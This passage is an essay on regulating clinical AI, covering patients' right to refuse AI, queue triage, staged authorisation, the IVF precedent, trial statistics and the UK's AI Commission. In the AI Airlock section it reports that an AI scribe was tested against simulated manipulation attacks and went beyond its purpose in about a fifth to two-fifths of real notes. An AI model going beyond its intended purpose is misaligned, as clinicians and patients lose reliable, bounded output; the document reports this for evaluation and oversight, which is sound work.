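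In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm treat AI as a special case and defend a patient's right to withdraw from its use in diagnosis and treatment planning, on three grounds. Physicians help patients form preferences and act on them, and a patient may not want a machine in that role. AI systems can be biased and opaque. A patient may also reasonably worry about AI's long-term effects on health care and society, and not want to contribute to them.

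Patients' preferences are a strong reason to refuse a system that recommends treatments, because it may contain a fixed view of what matters to patients, but a weak reason to refuse software that only marks spots on scans. Bias and opacity give patients a reason to refuse if they belong to a group the system serves badly, though doctors can be biased and opaque too. Worry about AI's effect on society applies to every use of AI in medicine, because it does not depend on the system's quality. Refusing for this reason resembles conscientious objection. Health services sometimes accommodate such objections at considerable cost, as when surgeons operate on Jehovah's Witnesses without giving them blood, but they do not promise that the result will be as good.

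The World Medical Association states the right more cautiously, saying that patients should be able to refuse AI-mediated interventions and ask for a human-only assessment "where feasible". Feasibility depends largely on which staff and skills the hospital has chosen to keep. In the Swedish trial of breast screening, a woman who refused AI could have had two radiologists read her scan, as was standard. The right could disappear without being formally abolished if every clinic dismissed its second readers, because a human-only assessment would then mean one radiologist, who might be out of practice at reading without AI.

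When a clinician can easily accommodate a patient's refusal of AI, there is little reason not to. Eastern Eye reports that Henrietta Hughes, a family doctor and the Commission's deputy chair, says many of her patients are comfortable with AI in their consultations but some say, "I don't want to talk to a robot". She considers that fine. She can switch the scribe off and type the notes herself, which takes a few minutes and has almost no effect on other patients.

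### A queue that nobody can leave

Some AI systems cannot be switched off for a single patient. Suppose an emergency department sends its head scans to one radiologist, who needs six minutes for each. Thirty scans are waiting, and software puts the ones it rates most likely to show a bleed first. A patient tells the nurse that he wants no AI in his care.

If the hospital agrees not to score his scan, it still has to give the scan a place in the queue. If it goes by time of arrival and he comes 20th, he waits two hours for a result, even if he has a bleed that the software would have put second. If, to be safe, the hospital puts people who refuse at the front, everyone else waits six minutes longer for each of them, and patients will soon learn to refuse. Wherever his scan goes, the software has still ordered the other 29 and so decided who is ahead of him, which means that refusing to have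 his own scan scored can't give him a place in the queue that the software did not affect.

When a hospital cannot remove a system, the World Medical Association's fallback is that the patient's data must "remain anonymous and non-traceable". This does little for a patient who objects to a machine deciding how long he waits, because the machine would still decide even if his data were anonymous. Taken literally, the safeguard would also make the system useless, because somebody has to connect the score to the right patient. It makes more sense as a limit on what the company may do with his scan afterwards.

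The Association's other proposal is "consent for governance". Where patients cannot be expected to understand the technology, they may consent to a system of oversight and place "justified trust" in physicians, institutions and regulators. People already do something similar when they agree to an anaesthetic without understanding the machine that delivers it, because they assume the hospital maintains it. But the man in the queue, unlike a patient offered an anaesthetic, cannot refuse. He has only been notified, and calling this consent overstates his say in the matter.

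"Justified" is also a demanding standard. Few countries in WHO's European region have a strategy for governing AI, and in those without one it may be hard to say what oversight a patient would be consenting to.

Ploug and Holm's right covers diagnosis and treatment planning, and a hospital would probably say that ordering a queue is neither. The Council of Europe's warning about the "operational" label applies to that reply. If the right did cover the queue, the hospital would have to run a second queue with a separate radiologist. A large hospital might manage this, but a small one could do so only by making other patients wait.

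The Commission's expectation that patients be informed is at least easy to meet. A notice in the waiting room could say that software helps to decide whose scan the radiologist reads first, and that anyone who feels worse should tell a nurse. Patients could not opt out of the queue, but they would know how to get a person to reconsider their place in it. This is close to what 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability asked for in the Commission's focus groups. They wanted plain information, the chance to speak to a person, and the ability to opt out where needed. *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* (2025) reports that Ploug and co-authors have also called for a right to a second opinion, and the World Medical Association wants patients to be able to dispute AI recommendations. Patients can have both rights even where they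 cannot refuse the software, because a nurse can reassess one patient without switching it off for all thirty.

A hospital that doesn't let patients refuse an AI system should need stronger evidence that the system works. Being able to decline gives patients some protection if the system turns out to be bad for people like them. A patient whose place in a queue is set by a ranking he can't refuse lacks that protection, so the hospital owes him evidence that the ranking works for his age group and kind of injury, not just on average. If it has no such evidence for some group, a nurse should check those patients' places herself without waiting for them to complain.

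## What can be settled before deployment and what only use can show

A hospital owes the patients in its queue some evidence that it can get only by using the software on real patients. Many questions about judgement, responsibility and trust raise the same difficulty. Hospitals could wait for answers before using a system on anyone, or start carefully and improve their answers with experience.

### The case for answering first

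The argument for waiting goes like this:

1. A patient can consent to an arrangement only if somebody has defined it.
2. It is fair to hold people to a duty only if they had that duty before the harm occurred.
3. Once hospitals have organised their work around a system, the arrangement is hard to reverse.
4. Hospitals should therefore settle who decides, who answers for harm and what patients may refuse before a system affects anyone's care.

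Suppose the man of 74 had asked who would read his chest scan. If the hospital had not decided whether the software would be allowed to file normal scans by itself, nobody could have told him, and he would have been agreeing to whatever the hospital chose later. But he could have agreed to a reading by a radiologist who uses software, even if nobody had settled whether software can be an epistemic peer. The first premise requires a definite arrangement, and people can agree on one while disagreeing about the philosophy behind it.

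The second premise explains what went wrong with the software update that led to his biopsy. Nobody at the hospital had the job of testing updates, and someone who did might well have found the extra false alarms in time. An inquiry that assigns the duty afterwards can protect only later patients. In Our Health Partnership's *Between Innovation and Integrity* (2025), a clinician on the UK's National Commission asks whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor is responsible when a system learns or adapts. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, from the trade body techUK, reports that techUK's members think unclear liability creates a "climate of fear" among those who make and use these systems. Companies have an interest in how the law settles liability, but patients' groups and clinicians also told the Commission that the law has gaps.

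A duty can apply before anyone has settled on a theory of blame. When the Commission reported, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, published guidance on how its schemes cover the use of AI.

How far the third premise holds depends on what the hospital wants to reverse. It can uninstall a program overnight, but training a radiologist takes five years after the first years as a doctor. A screening service that has let its second readers go can't quickly return to double reading, and doctors who have lost a skill may need time to regain it. AI tools can also come into wide use before anyone has studied their risks. Many British family doctors already use AI scribes, and hospitals are adopting similar software. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, wrote in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of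 AI* (2026) that it had only recently begun to investigate the use of these tools in hospitals, where the safety implications are not fully understood.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is hard to choose when to control a technology. At first people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and by the time there was strong evidence that it harmed children, manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around it.

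The lung software could follow the same course. The hospital could easily stop using it in the first month, but nobody would know yet whether radiologists will stop looking carefully at scans with low scores. Ten years later the hospital may know that they have stopped, but by then it may employ half as many radiologists.

Neither half of the dilemma always holds. Hospitals could foresee automation bias because psychologists had already studied it in aircraft cockpits. Widely used technologies can also be changed, as when countries removed lead from petrol, although that took decades.

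Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can monitor and cheaply correct, because he doubted that forecasting would ever be good enough. A hospital could follow this advice by keeping the previous version of the software ready to restore, signing short contracts and paying some radiologists to go on reading scans unaided. These measures cost money. AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% in the Swedish screening trial, and a service that keeps extra radiologists so that it can reverse its decision gives up part of that saving.

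### What experience adds to moral judgement

Philosophers who favour learning through use think that experience improves moral judgements as well as forecasts. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin argued for this in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s, both had worked with an American commission on the ethics of human research. Its members often agreed on whether a particular kind of experiment was acceptable, even when they disagreed about why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that much of our moral knowledge consists of judgements about cases. They defended casuistry, the method of starting from a case with a clear answer and examining how a harder case differs from it.

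The implanted defibrillator might be the clear case of delegation. An insulin app is similar because a doctor sets its limits beforehand, but it has to cope with more changes in a patient's life, such as a course of steroids. Discharging a woman with chest pain is even less like the defibrillator, because the right choice depends on how she feels about the risk. Real use reveals more considerations like these. If a program sends home a patient who is too embarrassed to call an ambulance a second time, hospital staff learn to ask about something the program's designers may never have considered.

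Casuistry is only as reliable as its starting cases and the people who judge them. Someone who begins with the defibrillator will probably allow more delegation than someone who begins with switching off a ventilator. People can also agree because they share a mistake. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. A similar survey in 1979 found that 97% preferred to tell them. A panel of doctors in 1961 could have compared cases at length and still agreed on the wrong answer.

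Another difficulty is that new technology can change the values by which people judge it. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra calls this technomoral change. The contraceptive pill is a common example, since people first judged it by a sexual morality that it then helped to change. Patients today may be uneasy about software reading their scans, but their grandchildren may think it careless for a doctor to read one without it. If so, a committee that decides now whether software should read scans will be using standards that later patients reject.

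This is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't show that the later standards are better. If patients get used to ten-minute visits with a screen and no longer miss having a doctor who knows them, they may have forgotten how valuable that was. Swierstra and his colleagues suggest writing scenarios of how a technology and people's morals might change each other. These can't predict which change will happen, but they can help a hospital decide what to record now, such as how often patients mention a worry that nobody asked about.

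### Introducing a system as an experiment

Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) starts from Collingridge's dilemma. Because some effects of a technology appear only in use, van de Poel proposes treating its introduction as an experiment on society and asking when such an experiment is acceptable. He lists 16 conditions, including that there should be no other reasonable way to learn the same thing. Those in charge should contain the risks, monitor what happens, expand gradually and be able and willing to stop. The people affected should be informed and able to withdraw, and any harm to them should be reversed or compensated.

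Another of van de Poel's conditions is a clear division of responsibilities for running and stopping the experiment. Although he leaves open what the experiment will show, he wants people to know from the start who may end it, so he accepts much of the case for answering questions before deployment.

Without such conditions, learning through use can cause serious harm. In *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, the Commission's chair, Denniston, compares AI with X-rays and antibiotics, whose risks medicine also had to learn to control. Some early X-ray workers lost fingers during that learning, and shops were still X-raying children's feet to fit their shoes in the 1950s.

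Critics object that this approach turns patients into research subjects. In a drug trial, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and volunteers sign a consent form and can withdraw. A patient who arrives during the first month of a new triage program may have none of these protections. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics review in England, describes the boundaries between research, innovation and care as increasingly blurred, and has asked for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research (HRA, 2026).

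One reply is that patients are subjects of an experiment whenever a hospital adopts something new, and the only choice is whether anyone records the results. The paediatrician Richard Smithells complained in 1975 that he needed permission to give a new drug to half his patients, but not to give it to all of them. A hospital that monitors a new system carefully should not have heavier duties than one that adopts it carelessly. However, this is at least as good a reason to ask more of careless hospitals as to ask less of careful ones.

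The other reply is that delay harms patients too. Suppose a new system has an 80% chance of preventing 2 serious harms per 1,000 patients, and a 20% chance of causing 6 extra ones. A health service treats 500,000 such patients a year, and one year of monitored use on a tenth of them is enough to find out which is true. With these invented figures, the results over two years are:

| What the health service does | Harms prevented on average | Extra harms if the system is bad |
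|---|---|---|
| Never uses it | 0 | 0 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing, then uses it everywhere | 200 | 3,000 |
| Uses it everywhere at once and cannot go back | 400 | 6,000 |
| Uses it everywhere at once and withdraws it after a year if it is bad | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Uses it on a tenth of patients for a year, then on everyone if it is good | 820 | 300 |

Waiting does badly here because nobody learns anything during the year. A year spent testing the system on old records would be worth more. Starting everywhere prevents the most harm on average, but only if the service can withdraw the system. The cautious start prevents 180 fewer harms on average than starting everywhere, but it reduces the worst result from 3,000 extra harms to 300. It also does about twice as well as a full start that nobody can reverse, which is the situation Collingridge feared.

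The objection about delay is therefore strong for a system that may save lives, or where patients have no doctor, but weak for one that mainly saves the hospital money. Answering some questions early may also not cause much delay. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, argues that much innovation cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate and evaluate it.

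### What Britain settled before IVF

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, raised a similar dispute about timing. In the early 1970s, the American ethicists Paul Ramsey and Leon Kass argued that nobody could rule out harm to a child conceived this way, and that the child could not consent to the risk. Britain's Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe long-term funding in 1971, partly because it wanted safety studies in other primates first. The pair found private money, and Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in July 1978.

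Britain had settled almost nothing by then. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and it reported in 1984. Parliament passed a law in 1990, and a statutory regulator began licensing clinics in 1991. Clinics had therefore treated patients for 13 years without statutory licensing, although a voluntary authority existed from 1985.

Warnock's committee settled one question well in advance. It recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, when no laboratory could come close to doing so. Researchers approached the limit only in 2016. The committee asked how people should treat an embryo, rather than trying to agree on when a person begins to exist. Most members could accept a limit, although three of the 16 opposed all embryo research.

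The wave of abnormal babies that some early critics of IVF had feared did not occur. The main harm came instead from multiple births. Doctors often transferred several embryos to improve the chance of pregnancy, which led to many twins and triplets, who are more likely to be born early and to die. Changes in practice later reduced the share of multiple births after IVF in the UK from about 28% in the 1990s to 6% in 2019, according to the regulator.

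Values changed too. Warnock's committee favoured anonymity for people who donated eggs or sperm, and the 1990 law protected it. Some of the children grew up and wanted to know who their donors were. Parliament ended anonymity for people who donated from April 2005 but kept the promise already made to earlier donors, so many people conceived before then still have no legal right to learn their donor's name.

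The history supports both sides. A ban until every question had an answer would have kept many couples childless for years, and might not have revealed the problem of twins. But the first patients and children suffered harm while doctors were learning, and a later rule could not fully repair that harm. AI is also harder to regulate, because an inspector can count 14 days but can't easily see whether a doctor who clicked "agree" exercised any judgement.

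### What a test without harm can rule out

Even an excellent trial before deployment can't exclude rare harms. Suppose a system harms a fraction p of patients, independently of one another. The probability that a trial with n patients will find no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harm in more than 95% of such trials. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so

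e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If none of the 900 patients in the IDx-DR study had suffered a given harm, the study would have excluded only rates above about 1 in 300. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 patients with no cases of that harm.

This is also the easiest case, because it assumes that the harm never happens without the system. If 1 patient in 10,000 already suffers the harm and the system doubles that rate, a trial needs roughly 235,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

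An average across all patients can hide how a program performs on a small group, and testing it on that group takes many more scans. If 1 patient in 50 has scars from old tuberculosis, a hospital must scan 1.5 million people to get 30,000 with scars like those of the man whose lung collapsed. These cases may not be independent, since one fault in the program can affect every patient with such scars. A substantial update to the program also makes some of the earlier evidence out of date.

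Before deployment, developers can measure how often a program that reads lung scans is wrong. They can run it on 30,000 stored scans in a few days without risk to anyone. They can also run it silently on new patients, with its scores hidden from everyone until the doctor has decided. Neither method shows what a tired radiologist will do with the output, which can matter just as much to the patient.

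### The British plan

The UK's National Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to Mondaq, 23 concern regulation throughout a product's working life, 11 concern shared responsibility, and 10 concern trust and transparency. Eastern Eye reports that Lawrence Tallon, head of the MHRA, told the BBC the existing rules were developed around products such as hip replacements, but AI products "learn, they adapt, they drift".

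People who answered the Commission's call for evidence wanted change for different reasons. According to HTN, 73% did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. techUK notes that two-thirds of industry respondents thought the rules restricted innovation.

The Commission's main answer to both complaints is staged authorisation. A new system would first get permission for use under close supervision and tight limits, then fuller permission once it had proved safe in practice. The MHRA compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Companies would start with hospitals that can show they are ready, and gather the missing evidence there.

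Monitoring would then continue as long as a product is in use. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and could face fines for breaking the rules. The Commission also wants contracts to state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of what happens after installation (Commission, quoted by HTN).

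The Commission recommends handling updates through "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what limits it will keep to. Once an assessor has approved the plan, updates within it need no full reassessment. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, the regulator supports such plans, but UK device law does not yet provide for them. A good plan could have prevented the man's biopsy, for instance by requiring the company to test each update on scans with tuberculosis scars and withhold it if false alarms rose.

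The government accepted the recommendations on 6 October. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) commits the government only to exploring staged authorisation. It sets deadlines of December 2026 for draft guidance on changes to devices and spring 2027 for a full timetable. Burges Salmon add that a working group will clarify the responsibilities of manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators. The argument for answering such questions before deployment implies that this group should have met before hospitals bought the software.

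The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare seems to have accepted that it could not settle everything. Its *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) record that in March 2026 members considered the view that work should not stall in search of one perfect scheme for accrediting and deploying AI, and should concentrate on the systems that affect patients most.

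### How far the learner-driver comparison goes

When doctors supervise a new system, as a driving instructor with a brake supervises a learner, the results show how safe the doctor and system are together. They show how safe the system would be alone only if the doctors record their own answers first and somebody counts how often they had to intervene. A learner who passes the driving test is also the same driver the next day, whereas an update may change the system after it has been tested.

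Even if a system treats 5,000 patients under supervision and harms none, that rules out only harm rates above about 1 in 1,700. The first hospitals to use it will also be the best prepared, so a good record there is weaker evidence of how it will perform in a hospital with old computers and too few staff. When the Commission reported, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation said the real test is whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at scale.

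Staged deployment can limit what a system may do as well as where hospitals may use it. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose three levels, in which the system first only raises alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes limited actions in narrowly defined cases. They argue that evidence should justify each step, but give no figure for how much is enough. Two of them work for a company in the field.

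### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA already tests some of these ideas in a programme called the AI Airlock, where it works with companies on products that fit badly into existing rules. It chose seven products from 51 applications for the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) includes an example of something that tests before deployment had missed.

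TORTUS is an AI scribe whose makers tested two safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run under real conditions. The safeguard that removes invented content worked in both. The other stops people from manipulating the program into doing things outside its purpose. It worked well against simulated attacks but had no significant effect in real conditions, because the clinicians were not trying to manipulate the program.

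The program still went beyond its purpose when nobody was attacking it. According to the MHRA, it did so in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and 20% with them. That drop is hard to reconcile with the finding of no significant effect, unless most of it came from the other safeguard. Either way, the company had tested for misuse that rarely happened, while ordinary use produced a problem in at least a fifth of notes.

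The Airlock also casts doubt on the assumption that human review stays equally effective. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, and workshop participants expected people to check such a reliable product less carefully over time. That prediction still needs to be tested. Participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each note and how much they edit, but a quick review with no edits may just mean that the note was good. Hospitals could learn more by occasionally giving reviewers practice cases with known errors, much as airports add images of fake weapons to the X-rays of bags.

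Another company in the programme, DeepX Health, makes software that sorts skin lesions by cancer risk. It explored whether a preapproved plan could reduce, in stages, how often a clinician confirms the result. Such a plan would be convenient, but it would put a decision about delegation inside a document about software changes. An engineer can show that an update keeps the error rate below a limit, but this doesn't settle whether a patient is owed a doctor's opinion. A regulator that lets a change plan remove the doctor should at least say so publicly.

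Small changes can also add up. Workshop participants looked at a weight-loss product from the company Numan. Each feature seemed low-risk on its own, but the blood results, the long memory of each user and the personal advice together made the product look like a medical device. A regulator who reviewed the features one by one could have missed this.

### The American and European approaches

The US already uses preapproved change plans, as with the insulin app UpDoc. States can also run staged trials, as Utah is doing with prescription renewals. Both approaches let Americans learn quickly, but a patient's protection may depend on which state she lives in.

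The European Union settles more of these questions in law before deployment. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies most medical AI that requires outside assessment as high-risk. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act is less strict than the World Medical Association's rule because it does not require a doctor to review every output. Like the American plans, it allows changes that the developer specified at the first assessment.

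Rules made in advance need definitions, which are hard to get right. The European Commission has consulted on guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. The trade association MedTech Europe replied that devices combining AI with hand-written rules could face legal uncertainty, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

### Sorting the questions

To decide when a question needs an answer, it helps to ask whether the first patient would be wronged if nobody had answered it, and whether using the system could show that the answer was mistaken. A question needs a firm answer before deployment if the first patient needs one and we would learn little from use, or learn it too late. It needs a provisional rule if staff must act on the first day but experience could give them good reason to change the rule. Some questions can wait for experience because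 they are about how people will behave.

| Subject | Answer first | Make a provisional rule | Learn from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | What the system may do without a clinician | Whether a clinician checks every output, and where the cut-offs are | Whether checking removes more errors than it adds, and whether reviewers stay alert |
| Delegation | Which decisions stay with people for now, such as ending life support | The limits for insulin doses, renewals and discharge | Which circumstances, missing from the rules, make a delegated decision go wrong |
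| Responsibility | Who explains a harm to the patient, who compensates him and who can switch the system off | How the hospital and manufacturer divide the cost | Which errors recur, and who is best able to prevent them |
| Trust | What patients hear about the system, and how they can reach a person | When patients may refuse it | Whether patients confide less, and whether their trust follows the system's performance |

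Ending life support belongs in the first column because routine use can't reveal a wrong prediction once doctors have withdrawn treatment.

Whether a clinician must check every output is harder to place. The World Medical Association presents the physician-in-the-loop rule as a principle, which would put it in the first column. It is a sensible starting rule for most new systems, since nobody yet knows how they will fail in a particular hospital. But a hospital can find out whether its reviewers remove more errors than they add, so it would be strange to adopt the rule and then ignore the result.

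People who think that only a moral agent may decide will say that no number of errors could change their view. They can still accept the same starting rule as people who care only about accuracy, just as most of Warnock's committee accepted a 14-day limit on embryo research for different reasons. The two groups will disagree later if human review turns out to injure more patients than it saves, and further use of the system will not settle that disagreement.

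The right to refuse is provisional for a more practical reason. A hospital can offer the right generously while it still has staff who read scans without AI. It may later find that almost nobody refuses, or that one group of patients often refuses because the system serves them badly. These findings call for different rules, and in the second case the hospital should fix the system before limiting the right.

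A provisional rule can easily become permanent, because the people who would have to change it get used to it or profit from it. Before the software is used on any patient, the hospital should therefore write down when it will review the rule, what result would change it and who has the power to act. For the lung software, it might decide to stop using the scores for patients with old tuberculosis scars if fewer than 40 in 100 of those with high scores turn out to have cancer. After the March update the figure was 25, so stopping at that threshold would have protected later patients like the man, provided that somebody was counting patients with scars separately.
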